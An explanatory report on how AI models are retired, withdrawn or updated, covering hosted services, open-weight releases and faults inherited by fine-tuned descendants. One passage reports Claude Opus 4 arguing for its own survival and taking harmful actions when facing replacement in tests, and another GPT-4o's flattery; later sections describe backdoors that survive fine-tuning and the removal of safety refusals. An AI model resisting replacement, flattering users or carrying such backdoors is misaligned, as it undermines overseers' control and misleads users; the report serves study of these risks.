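OpenAI may give less notice when safety or compliance concerns require it. Anthropic's retirement policy has no such exception, so in an emergency the company would have to rely on filters and other changes to the serving layer, or break its promise of notice. Neither company names a fault as the reason for any of the retirements it lists. Anthropic retires models mainly to free capacity for new ones, because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. An ordinary retirement will therefore remove a fault eventually, but its timing has little to do with how serious the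 fault is.

Some models remain in use after their official retirement. A customer with enough money may be able to keep using a faulty snapshot through OpenAI's dedicated capacity. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service. Outside developers can apply for API access, and Anthropic promises in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* to approve such requests liberally.

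Moving to a new version is hardest for customers with hosted fine-tunes. OpenAI shuts down fine-tunes along with their base models, so those built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. The self-serve platform closes to new training jobs eight days earlier, so customers who wait until the shutdown will be unable to train a replacement there.

Customers with fine-tuned models already had the most work to do. In Kim's data, replacing a retired model added a median of 693 lines of code to applications with fine-tuned models, compared with 6 lines for those that only sent prompts. The 693-line median comes from just 62 cases. It was lower in the sample that Kim's reviewers checked, but the gap there was still large.

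### What Anthropic says retirement costs

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that some users find a particular model more useful or appealing than its successor, even when the successor is more capable, and that researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones when the old ones are retired.

Anthropic's third concern is that the prospect of replacement may make a model misbehave. When Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in fictional test scenarios, it argued for its own survival. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. Fictional tests are limited evidence of how a model would respond to a real retirement. Anthropic's last concern, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

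Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again someday. That would help researchers and users attached to those models, but it would also bring back whatever faults the models had.

### GPT-4o's long retirement

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, many valued GPT-4o's tone and consistency, some had built their work around it, and a few treated it as a romantic partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised substantial notice before any future removal.

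Some of these users wanted to keep behaviour that others regarded as a fault. In November 2025 an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and argued that its training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. Roon thought the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem. That view is unfair to people who mainly wanted their usual tools back, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April. Still, customers who like a fault will not voluntarily switch to a better model without it, so the provider may have to force the change.

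OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API four days later. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI automatically moved existing ChatGPT conversations to newer models, but API customers had to choose a replacement and change their software.

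The GPT-4o snapshots from August and November 2024 are still running, but on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy promises six months' notice for generally available models, and the company doesn't explain why it gave only three. It may have used its exception for safety or compliance, but a problem specific to GPT-4o seems unlikely because GPT-4.1 has the same dates.

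By January, the November snapshot will be almost 26 months old, and GPT-4o will have lasted eleven months longer in the API than in ChatGPT. It stayed in use even though cheaper alternatives were available. In November 2025, OpenAI was already charging twice as much for text sent to GPT-4o as for text sent to the newer GPT-5.1.

### Cloud companies with their own dates

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only where Anthropic runs the service, which includes its own API, Microsoft Foundry, and one of the two ways to use Claude on Google Cloud. For models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives end dates that can differ by region.

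| Model | Anthropic's retirement date | Latest end date listed for Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 (Canada) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 (Mumbai, Seoul, Singapore) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026 (Canada) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
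| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 |

The longest gap in the table is sixteen months, during which Claude 3 Sonnet was gone from Anthropic's own API but a Canadian company could still use it through Amazon Bedrock. Customers who lose a model on Anthropic's API can't always switch to Bedrock, because Amazon closes a model to new customers once it schedules the model's retirement. Existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days.

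Anthropic still has some influence over these customers through pricing. After at least three months' notice, Amazon moves many older models into a final period called public extended access, when the model's developer may charge more. For Sonnet 4.5, this period starts on 8 January 2027. A higher price may persuade some customers to leave early, but those willing to pay can stay until April.

Google sets the retirement dates for the Claude service that it manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* listed 23 August 2026 as the retirement date for Claude 3 Haiku, four months after Anthropic's. Google may also retire a model before Anthropic does. In July 2026, Google Cloud listed 24 January 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 5, six months before Anthropic's. For Claude Sonnet 5, it listed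 24 December 2026, while Anthropic's earliest date is 30 June 2027. These are minimum guarantees, so Google may keep both models longer.

### Classified networks

A developer has even less control over a model on a military customer's isolated network. The extent of that control became an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (also called the Department of Defense). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The supply-chain designations that followed rest on two laws, so Anthropic challenged one in the appeals court in Washington and the other in California (Anthropic, 2026).

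In April 2026 Anthropic told the Washington court that it cannot reach a model after delivery, and the California court later found the same. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company denied having a "kill switch", and Newsday describes the statement as an attempt to rebut the supply-chain label.

At the hearing in May, the government raised a different worry, that the software might contain restrictions it "isn't aware of". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the company had no way to alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That answer covers changes after delivery but doesn't rule out that Anthropic trained a restriction into the weights beforehand.

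Anthropic therefore has no technical way to retire a model on these networks, and the department decides when to remove it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The department planned to phase Claude out over six months. It could instead have kept running an old version after Anthropic had shut down all its own copies.

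## Can released weights be withdrawn or updated?

A company that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has them. Anthropic, by contrast, knows which government department holds its classified copies of Claude, and it can at least offer that customer a replacement.

An open-weight model is a set of files. WizardLM-2 8x22B, which Microsoft researchers published in April 2024, has 141 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 280 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external disk. Once someone has copied the files, a program on their machine can run the model without an internet connection or any involvement from Microsoft.

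The maker of an open-weight model cannot patch or switch off copies that people have downloaded. Phone makers can send out security patches because each phone regularly checks their servers for updates, but a file of weights has no such mechanism. The maker also has no list of holders to warn. Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open weights, counts downloads, but this doesn't show how many people have a copy, since one person can download a model many times, pass it to colleagues or delete it the same day.

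Suppose OpenAI discovered that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, gave the wrong dose for a common drug. OpenAI could fix the error with further training and publish the corrected model as a new file, but a hospital running the old one would have to hear about the correction, then download, test and install the new file. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt updates, and that anyone who builds on such a model also inherits its flaws.

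Some software has something close to an update channel. Programs often load a model by the name of its Hugging Face repository, the online folder that holds its files. If the owner replaces those files, the program may fetch the new ones the next time it starts. The name then works rather like an alias for a hosted model, except that the user can stop the updates by specifying one revision or working offline.

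### What removal from a website can achieve

Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model. They still see some value in removing it from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, because this makes copies harder to find. That is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined ones can look for a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

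Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o but could not have reversed its release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. They agree that a developer can make a model much less accessible by no longer offering it, but see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

Their argument is based on how the two kinds of release work, and they describe no attempt to withdraw gpt-oss-120b. Companies have tried to withdraw other models, and the results depended on how far the files had spread and who was willing to host them.

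### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model it would share only with researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial licence. Within days someone posted a torrent of the weights on the web forum 4chan. Torrent users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central website to remove it from. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

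Meta stood by its release strategy and began sending takedown requests. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. Other users had copied it so often that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. Meta's agent did not have to list them all, because the network had more than 100 repositories and the agent believed most of them infringed Meta's rights as much as the original did.

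A single notice can therefore have a wide reach on a cooperative website, but this one had no effect on the torrent or on files people had already saved. In June 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, described a model that had become available to anyone in the world, without monitoring or oversight.

Meta's legal claim was also open to dispute. Someone posted on GitHub what looks like a language model prompt asking for a counter-notice on the grounds that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data. If a user files a counter-notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. GitHub also warns in its guide that copyright generally doesn't protect facts, including data. A court would have to decide whether weights count as data in this sense.

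### WizardLM-2, 2024

Microsoft acted much faster, deleting WizardLM-2 a few hours after its researchers in Beijing published it on 15 April 2024, because the team had forgotten to test it for toxicity (abusive or otherwise offensive output). Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. The team apologised and promised to run the tests and release the model again, teiss reported.

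Several people downloaded the model in the few hours before Microsoft deleted it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One of those copies, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still online in July 2026, more than two years later, and showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Its page listed the model under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, which gives users an irrevocable right to copy and share the work. If the licence was valid, Microsoft had little legal basis for demanding the copies back.

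Other companies ran the model for paying customers. OctoAI put it online just before Microsoft withdrew it, kept it available under the name mixtral-8x22b-finetuned, and arranged the missing test itself. Novita AI was offering the model through an API in October 2025.

The testing company Vijil gave WizardLM-2 9,900 provocative prompts and used a second model to detect toxic answers. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for its base model, Mixtral 8x22B. It failed 2 of the 50 prompts that Vijil had designed as attacks.

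OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and Mixtral 8x22B was easy to beat because nobody had yet trained it to behave as an assistant. OctoAI also reports that WizardLM-2 beat Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a popular assistant model already on the market, by 98.33 to 92.93. The 92.93 seems to be a mistake, because the other two totals are simple averages of the scores in nine categories, and the same calculation gives Mixtral 8x7B Instruct 98.49. WizardLM-2 was probably about as inoffensive as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, so Microsoft's failure to withdraw it may have done little harm, but the copies would have been just as hard to remove if the test had gone badly.

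In May 2025, the leader of the team best placed to correct the model announced that the whole team had left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent (Wiggers, 2025, *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*).

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, spread in the same way as a language model's. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links and captions used to train the model, included child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, who wrote the report, argued that reputable platforms could stop offering old versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards and were often used to generate abusive images. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making an older version disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet.

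The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, which had published it there, removed it on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher asked the company why the model was still available. Runway told reporters that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

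People downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before its removal, making it the most popular image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). They did so even though newer versions with more safeguards were free. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train version 1.5, had already released those newer versions and says it filtered their training data.

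After the removal, the model was still on Civitai, another site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of models derived from it. According to the article, Civitai said it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. By 7 September, nine days after Runway deleted the original from Hugging Face, a community account had uploaded a copy there. In aki0327's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user asked for help with the dead link, and the reply recommended that copy.

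Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads of the copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million by November. Since the number fell, it must count recent downloads rather than a running total. If it covers a month, as Hugging Face's counters normally do, monthly downloads from the main copy fell by more than a third in the first eight months and by about 60% in fifteen.

These figures are among the few available on how much a removal deters people, and they are hard to interpret. Some of the fall must be due to the model's age, since better image generators kept appearing. Some users probably switched to Civitai or to other copies. The counts also include automated systems that download the same file repeatedly, and a dead link would have stopped some of those without deterring anyone.

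Runway's withdrawal was also fairly weak, because the company deleted only its own repository and Hugging Face allowed someone else to upload the same files. A platform that refused to host the model at all would create a bigger obstacle. It could easily detect exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. An uploader could get round this check by altering a single weight, but many casual users would not know how. Neither this case nor WizardLM-2 fully tests the claim by Bengio and colleagues, because the main platform continued to host both models.

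Withdrawal can also stall when a model's ownership is unclear. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, the site received a takedown request in an earlier dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 but did not know what Runway and Stability AI had agreed about the rights. Hugging Face marked the repository as disputed and asked both companies to explain their positions publicly.

### Gemma, 2025

On 31 October 2025, Google removed Gemma, its family of small open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where people can try Google's models without installing anything. It never tried to withdraw the weights. Hours before the removal, Senator Marsha Blackburn had published a letter complaining that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers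 and had seen non-developers asking it factual questions. VentureBeat reported that developers could still use the model through Google's API.

In a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. She was right about those copies, but the removal did affect the users Google had mentioned, who had come across Gemma on a website and were unlikely to install it themselves.

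The senator also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent accusations when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the fault. One question is weak evidence for that, since Gemini is a much larger model. Even if she was right, improving Gemini would not have changed any copy of Gemma. She demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them, which Google could have done for Gemini but not for downloaded Gemma weights.

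Google brought Gemma back to AI Studio in 2026 with a new version, Gemma 4. By then developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*.

### Licences that require updates

Some developers have tried to use licence terms to get users to update, since they have no technical way to make them. When Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, its terms required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Willison (2024) found nearly the same wording in two older licences, Stable Diffusion's CreativeML OpenRAIL-M and one from BigScience, an international research project that published an open language model in 2022.

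The duty is vague as written. It has no deadline, and "reasonable efforts" might not include weeks of retesting. It is also unclear which version of Stable Diffusion is the latest. Runway published version 1.5, while Stability AI published the later versions and emphasises that it neither released nor maintained 1.5. A user who stayed on 1.5 could argue that Runway had never offered anything newer.

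Google has since dropped the requirement. The update clause in the *Gemma Terms of Use*, as modified on 1 April 2026, states only that Google may update Gemma from time to time. Google still reserves the right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license contains a similar clause.

Google can enforce its right to remotely restrict use of Gemma when the model runs on Google's computers. For example, it can close the account of a customer who uses Gemma on its cloud to write scam emails. If the same customer runs Gemma on a laptop, Google still has the right but can't enforce it remotely because it has no connection to the model.

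Google's other remedy is to terminate the agreement, after which the user must delete every copy of Gemma and every derivative. On paper, this reaches much further than a takedown notice. The terms count models trained to imitate Gemma's outputs as derivatives, and they bind users who got the weights from someone other than Google. Anyone who passes the model on must also pass on the restrictions.

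But Google may terminate only when a user has broken the terms, so the terms give it no general power of recall. If Gemma itself turned out to be faulty, Google could not order a clinic that had followed the terms to delete it. Regulators may have wider powers, depending on the law.

Enforcement against a private holder would be slow. Google would have to learn that the person had the model, establish what they were doing with it and then sue, under these terms in Santa Clara County, California. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that licence terms for open weights are often hard to enforce, citing reports that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited military use. A duty to update would be even harder to enforce than a ban on certain uses, because running an old version leaves even fewer outward signs than a forbidden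 use does.

In the LLaMA case, Meta relied on copyright and sent its notice to a website. This was easier than enforcement against private holders because the website had a public address and a procedure for complaints, which private holders lack.

Google gave up most of these rights for its newest open models. *Gemma 4* (2026) announces that Google is releasing them under Apache 2.0 because developers already understand that licence. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, does not require holders to update, and gives Google no right to restrict use remotely. This changes little for holders who would have ignored the old terms. But a large company with a legal department might have followed them, and Google can no longer use them to press such a company to replace a faulty version.

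### Why holders may want a permanent copy

Willison disliked the update clause because one of the main benefits of running a model yourself is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. Customers of hosted models get that protection only until the provider retires the version they use. A firm that downloads a model can keep using the same weights for as long as it has a machine that runs them.

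VentureBeat drew a similar lesson from the Gemma affair. Developers with a local copy could keep working, but those who had used the model only in AI Studio lost access overnight, and Google did not clarify whether it had saved their projects.

Researchers gain even more from downloaded weights, because they can check the file's hash in a few minutes and rule out changed weights as the cause of a different result. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this when the pinned GPT-4o evaluator's results changed. Other laboratories can also repeat an experiment with exactly the same weights, even if the developer has closed. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that allowed independent researchers to do safety research on a system close to the most advanced of its time.

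Holders can also correct a model without waiting for its maker. They can put a filter in front of it, rewrite its instructions or fine-tune it on examples of better answers. OctoAI's customers got a toxicity test of WizardLM-2 within days, while Microsoft's own test was still pending. A hospital could repair the drug-dosage fault in its copy of gpt-oss-120b on the day it found the problem, if it employed someone with the skills.

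Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let more people look for flaws and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Communities that could never afford to train a large model, such as speakers of a minority language, can also adapt an open one.

However, a holder's repair, like a developer's, doesn't reach copies held by others. A hospital that fixes its own copy leaves another hospital's copy unchanged. A developer also can't let holders repair a model without letting them undo its own repairs.

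How much this permanence matters depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues think that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. An embarrassing or unreliable model can stay in circulation for years and do only tolerable harm. Permanence would be much harder to accept in a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because its developer might discover the danger only after release. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so a dangerous ability that appears first in a hosted model may soon appear in a downloadable one.

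## Do fine-tuned descendants keep the original model's faults?

Many people who use an open-weight model run a version that a volunteer has compressed or a company has trained further for its own purposes, rather than the file its developer published. Suppose a software firm fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to write hospital discharge letters before anyone noticed that the original model gave the wrong dose for a common drug. The firm's model would probably still give the wrong dose, even though it would have its own weights and name, and its web page might not mention OpenAI.

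### How people make new models from old ones

Fine-tuning goes through training examples one at a time, making small changes to the model's weights so that the desired answer becomes more likely. The fine-tuned model's weights are the original weights plus the total of these changes. Some developers publish only the changes, in a compact file called an adapter, which users load on top of the original model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found 49,982 usable adapters among about 835,000 models on Hugging Face.

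Few discharge letters mention any one drug, so the firm's training would barely change the weights that produce the wrong dose. Fine-tuning often changes a model very little overall. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional to each other and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent.

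Quantization rounds a model's weights without training it on new examples. Most of the model's behaviour survives because each weight stays close to its old value. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a version of Mistral 7B that someone had compressed to 4.4 gigabytes, less than a third of the usual size. Its similarity score was 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model with the same layout.

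People usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model. In one common method, the maker takes the base's weights B, subtracts them from the weights of each fine-tune, W₁ and W₂, and adds back a chosen share of each difference:

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.47 and 0.54 in the two fine-tunes, adding half of each difference to the base gives a merged weight of 0.50 − 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.505. The sum includes the full base weight, so a fault in the base will usually pass to the merged model. A fault that only one fine-tune learned is less certain to survive, because the merged model gets only half of that difference. But behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so halving the difference might leave the fault as strong as before or remove it completely.

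A cosine similarity of 0.9998 between two models' weights doesn't guarantee that the models behave alike. A change that is tiny when averaged over billions of weights can give a model a new writing style or stop it refusing dangerous requests.

### How large model families are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One fairly small family descends from IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 children, 5 of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

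Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 recorded links on Hugging Face between a fine-tuned model and its parent. They could trace the fine-tuning back to a grandparent in 40,922 cases and to a great-grandparent in 10,965. Most recorded families are therefore wide and shallow, though a few chains of derivatives run to nearly 40 generations. These figures date from 2025. In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir reported 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, about a million more than when the links were counted.

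Quantized copies rarely have descendants, but people download them often. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by quantizing them, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, the quantized share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. If OpenAI replaced the faulty gpt-oss-120b on its own page, each group would have to convert and publish the new file, and its users would then have to download it.

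Records of which models derive from which are poor. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a listed parent. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since models trained from scratch have no parent. But the parent field is optional, and nobody checks what makers enter in it.

Studies disagree about how many models have a model card, the page on which a maker describes a model. Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% have none, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The first figure probably includes models whose cards contain nothing useful about their origins. An earlier count in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that at least 36% of models had no card, and that including models with such uninformative cards raised the total to about 60%.

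Even informative model cards often named the original ancestor but not the immediate parent. If a third company fine-tuned the discharge-letter model and credited only OpenAI, its customers would have no way to learn of a fault the software firm had introduced.

Information also gets lost from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's. The licence also changed in about 15% of the parent–child pairs they could compare. When a child of a model under Google's Gemma terms has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are both permissive. Some developers have therefore probably broken Google's requirement to pass on its restrictions, and people who download their models may never learn that the restrictions exist.

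### Faults that pass from parent to child

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests inheritance most directly. It covers 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those that psychologists find in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. For example, a model that has just read "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" tends to choose a higher allocation than a model that has not.

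The researchers fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of examples, one originally used for each model. They ran each combination three times to account for chance. Models with the same parent had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the fine-tuning examples. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

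The original model's test scores can still be a poor guide to how a fine-tuned version will behave. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after its original fine-tuning. OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues think that models acquire a hidden tendency in their first, general training and that fine-tuning brings it out. A developer could therefore test a base model, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a fault.

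These biases come from general training on enormous amounts of text. Later training might more easily overwrite a fault that a developer adds late, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) offers a little evidence of this, in a single example. After faulty fine-tuning, a model that describes pictures responded to one image by inventing a skydiving scene. Further, harmless training reduced the fault without removing it. The model then gave a judgmental, stereotyped description instead, and its score for bad behaviour fell from 95 to 55.

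Backdoors are harder to remove by fine-tuning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by an attacker. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in two of Alibaba's Qwen models survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. This is unsurprising, because clean data seldom contains the trigger, so training on it rarely changes how the model responds to the trigger.

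In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a model without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked only sorting accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

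Restrictions on political topics may also be inherited, though the evidence is weaker. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models, including open-weight ones, were more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about another country. The paper argues that any restriction in the weights will carry over to every fine-tuned version. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about products built on DeepSeek. Neither study tested descendants.

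Some inherited faults lie in a model's files rather than in what it has learned. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, often because the file could run hidden code when a program loaded it. Only 136 of them had recorded fine-tuned children, and the scanner had also flagged 43 of those 419 children. The true number may be higher. One flagged model had 24 children, 20 of which still used the old, riskier file format, and the scanner had not checked most of them. This kind of fault is easy to fix, since a maker can save the same weights in a safer format.

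### Safeguards that weaken

Fine-tuning does much more damage to the effects of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit Qi and colleagues with showing in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can weaken a model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning on harmless examples can too.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why safety training is fragile. It mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that doesn't open with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" may go on to comply. It also depends on a small fraction of the weights. And because developers train models on far more general text than safety examples, further training tends to return a model towards its earlier behaviour. These explanations do not apply to a wrong dose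 that a model learned from general text.

How much safety is lost depends on details that a maker might never think about. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models. Changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the training examples, changed the safety scores, often substantially. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the harmless examples that reduce safety most are those that the model represents internally in a similar way to harmful data.

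*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports on three speech-processing models that complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning them on specially selected harmless recordings raised compliance to as much as 87%. An ordinary company would not select its data this way, but it might collect similar data by accident.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had made and published, which gives a better idea of what happens in practice. Seven descendants of a small Llama model scored about 3 points lower on safety than their parent on average, with a median loss of 2. The worst lost 14 points, while one was 6 points safer than the parent. The average loss rises to 4.9 points if it includes a version of Llama from before its safety training, but that model is an ancestor of the parent.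 The descendants lost more in general ability, about 9 points on average. In a second family, of four Qwen models, safety did not fall on average.

Han and Takahashi tested only eleven derivatives of two small models and favoured well-documented ones, whose makers may have been more careful than most. Their test may also miss some of the damage. Someone had altered one of the seven Llama derivatives specifically to remove its refusals, yet its score fell by only 1.9 points. Either the original model refused little to begin with or the score is not very sensitive.

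Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model reveals little about its derivatives. This is too strong for the Llama family that Han and Takahashi studied, where five of the seven derivatives scored within 6 points of the original. Still, one derivative lost 14 points, and a buyer could not have known in advance which one it would be.

Fine-tuning can preserve a model's fault while removing the safeguard that limited it. For example, the original gpt-oss-120b might have given the wrong dose and then advised the reader to check with a pharmacist. A version trained on thousands of confidently worded discharge letters could easily repeat the wrong dose and omit the advice.

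### Safeguards removed on purpose

Some people modify models specifically to remove refusals. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk apparently given in late 2025, Casper described searching Hugging Face for two words commonly used to label such models and finding about 7,000. The count is rough because a search by name may include several quantized copies of the same model and misses any model whose maker did not advertise the change.

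Developers have not found a reliable way to stop people from removing the safeguards of open-weight models. In 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and found that people could modify every one to bypass its safeguards, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The finding shows that such changes are possible, not how often people make them. Even if a developer publishes a new version with stronger refusals, someone can make an unsafe descendant of that version too.

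Some people remove a model's refusals without wanting to cause harm. A security researcher, for example, may need a model that will discuss attacks, and would see a correction that restored the refusals as a new fault.

### Finding descendants when records are missing

If OpenAI wanted to warn everyone who built on the faulty gpt-oss-120b, it would first have to find them. A provider has complete records of the fine-tunes it hosts. For downloaded weights, the developer can start with model cards. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) shows how useful these cards are when they exist. In the benchmark, a program ranks possible parents for a model and scores 1 if it always puts the right one first. A method that used only the known links between models scored 0.55. Moving any model named in the card's text to the top of the list raised the score to 0.83.

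When the model card is missing or wrong, investigators can compare weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's program samples weights from the same positions in two models and calculates how similar they are. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. In a test on models with documented origins, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For a model mixed from three parents in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

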